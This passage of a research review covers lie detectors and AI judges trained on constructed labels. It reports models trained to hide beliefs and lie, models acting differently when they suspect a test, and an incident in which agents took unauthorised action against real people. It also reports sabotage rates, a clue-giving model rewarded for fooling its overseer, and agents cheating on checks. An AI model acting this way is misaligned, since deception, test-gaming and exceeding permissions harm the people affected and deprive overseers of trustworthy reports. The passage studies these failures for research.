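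Cooney and colleagues also tried to create lies that the model demonstrably knows are false. They trained 13 models to hide something and kept only test answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. For example, one model believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée".

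The researchers had not trained the models on translation tasks like this one. Across various indirect tests of this kind, the newer models with a gender secret used the hidden belief 78% of the time, which is better evidence that they hold the belief than a rehearsed denial would be. The researchers looked for similar evidence in seven existing families of trained models and found little in most, so earlier results with those models are hard to interpret.

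The next table compares models instructed to lie with models trained to lie. It gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of lies caught and the percentage of honest answers not flagged as lies. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 85 | 52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 81 | 65 |
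| Classifier that uses replies to unrelated questions | 85 | 50 |

The first probe's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its problem was a badly placed threshold. A separate judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82%, but the test favoured it because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the truth.

That selection also limits the reply to Smith and colleagues. To confirm that a model is lying, researchers need some other way to detect what it believes. They can therefore build test cases only from lies they can detect in that way, so the test would leave out a model that always conceals its beliefs.

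Another reply is that instructed and uninstructed lies may have enough in common for one detector to work on both. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B reasons to deceive without telling it to. A probe trained on instructed deception reached 89.3% balanced accuracy on these cases, close to the 93.4% for a probe trained on uninstructed deception. The probe trained on uninstructed deception reached 98.0% on instructed cases.

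The probe trained on examples made to order did less well when it also had to identify the type of deception, recognising only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions. A language model wrote the scenarios for Luikham's uninstructed cases and another model labelled the answers, so Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play apply to these cases too.

### Models that recognise the test

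A model may recognize that a constructed scenario is artificial and treat it as an exercise. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether prompts from an honesty test were likely to appear in real use. Larger and newer models generally found them unconvincing. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't show that they would have noticed unprompted.

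Models themselves can also raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents in a routine security test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated the behaviour of the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In replays of the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested.

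The newer models may be better behaved, or may behave better when they suspect a test. The same uncertainty affects AISI's tests of whether models would continue an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI advises caution, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

This creates two problems for developers who construct examples of deception. A model that suspects a test may refuse to misbehave, leaving them with few examples, or it may play along, which makes the label "deceptive" doubtful. Also, if the deceptive examples come from artificial scenarios and the honest ones from ordinary conversations, a detector could score well by recognising tests rather than deception. Taking both kinds of example from the same scenarios would remove that clue.

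A model's belief that it is in a test can also be wrong. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to real systems. A detector that learned to ignore misconduct in apparent simulations could have missed all four.

More realistic scenarios should make it less likely that a model is only role-playing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test cases that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from records of real use. Even with such cases, a developer still has to find out what the model believed before labelling its answer a lie.

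## When does a judge trained on constructed labels fail?

A judge trained on constructed labels can fail even when every label is correct. The data may fit a rule other than the one the developer intended, or leave out errors the judge will later have to catch. On questions of taste, it is unclear what a correct label would be. Much of the evidence comes from judges that learned from answer keys or from general training, so applying it to constructed labels is often an inference.

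### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer collects correct answers from a model, introduces an error into a copy of each, and trains a judge to tell the two apart. The judge should learn to reject wrong answers, but the rule "reject altered answers" fits the data equally well. The table shows which of four answers to 17 × 24 each rule rejects.

| Answer | Where it came from | In the training data? | "Wrong" rule | "Altered" rule |
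|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | The model | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| 340 + 68 = 418 | The developer changed the total | Yes | Reject | Reject |
| 340 + 78 = 418 | The model, by mistake | No | Reject | Accept |
| 68 + 340 = 408 | The developer changed the order | No | Accept | Reject |

The rules disagree only on the last two rows, which the training data do not contain. Both rules therefore have the same training loss, and a million more examples like the first two rows would not separate them. Which rule a real network learns is an empirical question, and probably depends on how easily the network can detect alterations. OpenAI's classifiers for inserted bugs got better at detecting them as the classifiers grew, so a larger judge may find the "altered" rule easier to learn.

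The "altered" rule can fit the labels in real data better than the "wrong" rule does. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 untouched answers as good and 1,000 damaged copies as bad, but 50 of the untouched answers contain mistakes that nobody noticed. The "altered" rule matches all 2,000 labels, while the "wrong" rule matches only 1,950.

Examples like the fourth row are easy to make, because the developer can use the same construction step to make harmless changes and label the results as good. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar for lie detectors when they broke the link between telling the truth and obeying the prompt.

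Examples like the third row take more work to collect, because someone has to find real mistakes in unaltered answers. Without them, the judge could still learn a rule that is too narrow, such as "reject answers whose numbers don't add up". That rule gives the right verdict on the first, second and fourth rows but wrongly accepts the third, because 340 + 78 is 418 and the mistake is in the multiplication.

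### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

A similar ambiguity worries researchers who want AI systems to report what they know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell what happened.

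The reporter might become what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which passes on the prediction model's information about the vault. It might instead become a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would give. Their answers differ if someone swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, because the prediction model must account for the swap to predict the video correctly, but a person watching still sees a diamond.

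Both reporters have the same training loss if the people who label the simple cases make no mistakes. If they make some mistakes, training favours the human simulator, just as unnoticed mistakes favour the "altered" rule.

Christiano and colleagues consider a remedy that amounts to labelling by construction. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then records what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will not notice, so a reporter that copies observers will get this example wrong.

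But a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough person, who checks for all hundred weaknesses, would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands. Planted errors have the same limit, because the person who plants an error can vouch for it only because it is one that a person can think of.

Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the operator AI assistants that explain new science. They object that the prediction model may pick up knowledge that assistants could explain only with much more computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses changing the training objective to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator's answers might vary too little. But a bad reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video.

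These counterexamples show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method with one plausible way to fail. Experiments with constructed pairs are more encouraging. The judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* also got better at judging ordinary answers rated by people, which would be unlikely if it had learned only to spot the construction step.

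### Known bad answers but no known good ones

Damaging an answer usually makes it worse, but an untouched answer may already be wrong. On tasks that people can do, someone can check the originals first. On harder tasks, the developer has damaged answers that are almost certainly flawed and untouched answers of unknown quality. Elementary probability is enough to work out what a judge can learn from such data.

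Suppose a warning sign, such as an unexplained step, appears in 20% of damaged answers and 10% of untouched ones. Suppose also that planted flaws resemble natural ones, so the sign appears in 20% of naturally flawed answers too. Of 1,000 untouched answers, 100 have the sign. If 100 of the 1,000 are flawed, about 20 of those will have it, so an untouched answer with the sign has a 20% chance of being flawed. If 400 are flawed, about 80 will have it, and the chance is 80%. In general,

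P(flawed | sign) = π × r,

where π is the share of untouched answers that are flawed, and r is how many times more common the sign is in damaged answers than in untouched ones. Here r is 2.

The training data look the same whether π, the share of answers that are flawed, is 10% or 40%, so the judge cannot learn that share or what score should count as a pass. It can still learn which answers are more likely to be flawed, because the chance of a flaw always rises with r.

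The data do set an upper limit on π. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so if a sign has an r of 2, at most half of the untouched answers are flawed, and if it has an r of 5, at most a fifth are. If the developer also knew of a sign that never occurs in sound answers, its r would give π exactly, but recognizing such a sign takes the expertise that the developer lacks.

The method depends on planted flaws resembling natural ones. If every available proof relies on the same mistaken lemma, the damaged copies will rely on it too, and the judge will learn nothing about that mistake. The label on each preference pair is still correct, because the damaged proof is worse than the original. But a judge that only ranks answers will pick the best of 16 wrong proofs without indicating that all 16 are wrong.

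A judge that knows only what bad answers look like may also reward a model for saying less. The nearest evidence comes from *RLAC* (2025), which trains a model against a critic. The critic names a claim it suspects is false, and an outside program, the validator, checks that claim. The table shows the average number of facts in biographies of eight sentences:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
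|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
| Against a frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Against a critic trained alongside the model | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |

With the frozen critic, the biographies had the highest share of correct facts, but they also lost correct facts. A critic that checks only for false claims does not penalise omissions. The critic trained alongside the model had the same task but did not cause this loss, so the loss is not inevitable. Neither critic was trained on one-sided constructed labels, so the connection to such labels is an inference.

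Some construction steps avoid the problem because they supply good answers as well as bad ones. A program that builds a system around a Lyapunov function starts with a correct answer that an expert might never find. There is no comparable way to build a research question around a plan that is certain to be good.

### Blind spots that the judge and the constructor share

In several of the methods described earlier, the same model or a close relative writes the good answer, makes the worse one and judges the pair. If the model cannot detect some kind of error, it is unlikely to plant that error in the worse answer. It will also miss the error in its supposedly good answers, and a judge trained on these pairs will probably miss it too.

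Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of judges in a group of ten. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made between systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

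Choosing a different model as the judge may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and early results suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to prevent it. Some of the agreement may be harmless. As *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points out, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may reasonably converge on them.

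Models also tend to favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. The bias could do the most harm where people still do better work than models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that these tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. Such work has no answer key that could be used to check a judge for bias.

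A judge trained on constructed pairs may start with the same bias. If one model writes both answers in every pair, training never compares that model's answers with better ones from another source, so it is unlikely to remove the bias. A developer could test this inference by adding pairs in which a human answer is known to be better.

Related models can still catch each other's mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a weaker model judge answers to programming and logic problems from a stronger model by the same developer. In one version of the test, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed; in the other, a second copy of it acted as a critic.

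The critic raised the judge's average F1 score for right and wrong answers by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made almost no difference in the other two pairings.

In one successful case, the problem asked for a tree (a branching network) of n points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program ruled out totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge had accepted the program after trying the supplied examples. When shown the critic's objection, it confirmed that a tree of three points cannot have a total of 3, because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

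In one failed case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge dismissed this by citing a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked their objections. Five pairings are too few to show that this holds generally, and the experiment used only answers that a program could check.

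Checks that do more than read the answer may avoid some shared blind spots. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 AI agents that did research over 12 weeks. Running the agents' code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when reading only the text.

### What happens when a model trains against the judge?

Developers usually test a judge on answers that nobody selected for the scores it gives them. Training a model to score well, or keeping the highest-scoring of many answers, does select for those scores. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain an error that the judge misses, and, in the worst case, the judge scores these answers above all others. Choosing the best of 16 answers will then return a flawed one 28% of the time, and choosing the best of 100 will do so 87% of the time. Because the judge has learned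 to mark down planted errors, the errors in the selected answers will tend to be of kinds that nobody planted.

Judges can get worse even without this pressure, because new models write differently. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained each of three models as a judge in three ways, using older, weaker models' answers to difficult maths problems. All nine did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on answers from newer, stronger models.

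Eight of nine judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on older ones, so the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Further training an old judge on newer answers also narrowed the gap between its scores on old and new answers, so developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch each time.

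Judges can also do worse on new questions than on questions from their training set, even when the training questions are paired with fresh answers. Singh and colleagues found this in 17 of 18 comparisons, with gaps of up to 10.2 points. The labels came from answer keys, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gaps. A judge trained on constructed labels will probably face the same difficulties, in addition to any mismatch between planted and natural errors.

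Experiments with simulated overseers show how a model can exploit a flaw in its judge. Researchers trained a small language model to give clues in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A good clue leads a partner to pick many good words before a bad one. With an overseer that checked every word, the model's clues led to an average of 3.3 good words.

An overseer that ignored two of the four bad words estimated the score at 4.2, but the true score was 2.8. When the model was also rewarded for fooling this overseer, the true score fell to 1.7, while the overseer's estimate was still 4.0.

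Adding a critic that pointed out dangerous bad words fully made up for this flaw. It did not help when the overseer looked at every bad word but underestimated how likely the partner was to pick two of them. The overseer still has to recognise that an error matters after the critic points it out.

The frozen critic in *RLAC* became less useful as the answering model changed. In the programming experiments, the critic wrote tests meant to expose bugs. Over three rounds of training, the share of its tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic trained alongside the model stayed above 39%. Fewer bugs in the code cannot be the whole explanation, because the model trained against the frozen critic solved slightly fewer problems than the one trained with the updated critic (92.1% compared with 93.3%). The frozen critic's tests had become small variations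 on earlier ones, which the model could pass without fixing its bugs.

Training the critic and the model together therefore helps, but it relied on a validator. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in the biography task, the share of correct facts fell slightly during training, from 61.9% to 60.7%. A developer with no validator could plant fresh errors in the improved model's answers and retrain the judge on those. The judge would then keep up with the model's style, but it might still miss the mistakes that had earned high scores. *RLAC*'s results don't show whether this retraining would be enough.

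Training against a flawed judge can favour undetected errors even if the model never attempts to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Lower rates of cheating in the newest models would therefore not rule out this failure. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security startup Gray Swan, in which agents could pass a check without doing the task. The rate of cheating was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and in double figures for several other models. These tests measure whether a finished model takes a shortcut, not whether its training favoured undetected errors.

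### Whose standard does the label record?

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions of fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room, but many judgments people want from AI systems are about value or taste. Suppose a developer believes that a letter of condolence should be short and plain, and creates the worse examples by adding ornate phrases to letters. The judge learns to prefer plain letters. Each label correctly records which letter departs from the developer's standard, but a reader who likes ornate letters would prefer the other one.

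More careful construction cannot resolve this disagreement. It makes the labels more accurate when the developer plants factual errors, but when the developer constructs bad style, it makes them agree more closely with the developer's taste. This follows from what the labels mean, so it holds however well the judge performs in experiments.

Even a detailed written standard may leave out part of what people care about. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" at grading work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human ratings. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when their instructions included warnings about that model's known weaknesses.

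The judges also tended to give lower grades than people did. They may have read the criteria too literally, or people may have followed unwritten conventions. Reluctance to give top marks and disagreement among the human raters could also have contributed, and the data in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cannot separate these explanations. The study examined grading rather than training on constructed examples, but a model that builds examples from a written standard could miss the same conventions, and the judge would then learn from examples that lack them.

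The best defence of constructed labels is that they come from a written standard, which people can inspect and argue about. Human raters apply standards too, but they rarely write them down, and they often disagree. A judge trained on their choices learns a mixture of their tastes that nobody decided on. With a written standard, someone who objects can point to a particular sentence, and the developer can change it and regenerate the examples.

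Such revisions can matter. In Anthropic's work on classifiers for dangerous requests, expanding the written list of permitted content was one of the changes that turned an unusable prototype into a practical system. The researchers could tell from counting refusals that something was wrong, and the list gave them something specific to revise. This does not show that the revised list permits the right content.

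Outsiders can challenge a standard only if the developer publishes it along with some of the examples. A model asked to write plainly might write curtly, and the judge would then learn to rate curt letters higher even though the standard doesn't require curtness. Labelling the ornate letter "breaks the rule against ornament" instead of "worse" would also let anyone who later uses the data see which standard it reflects and decide whether they share it.
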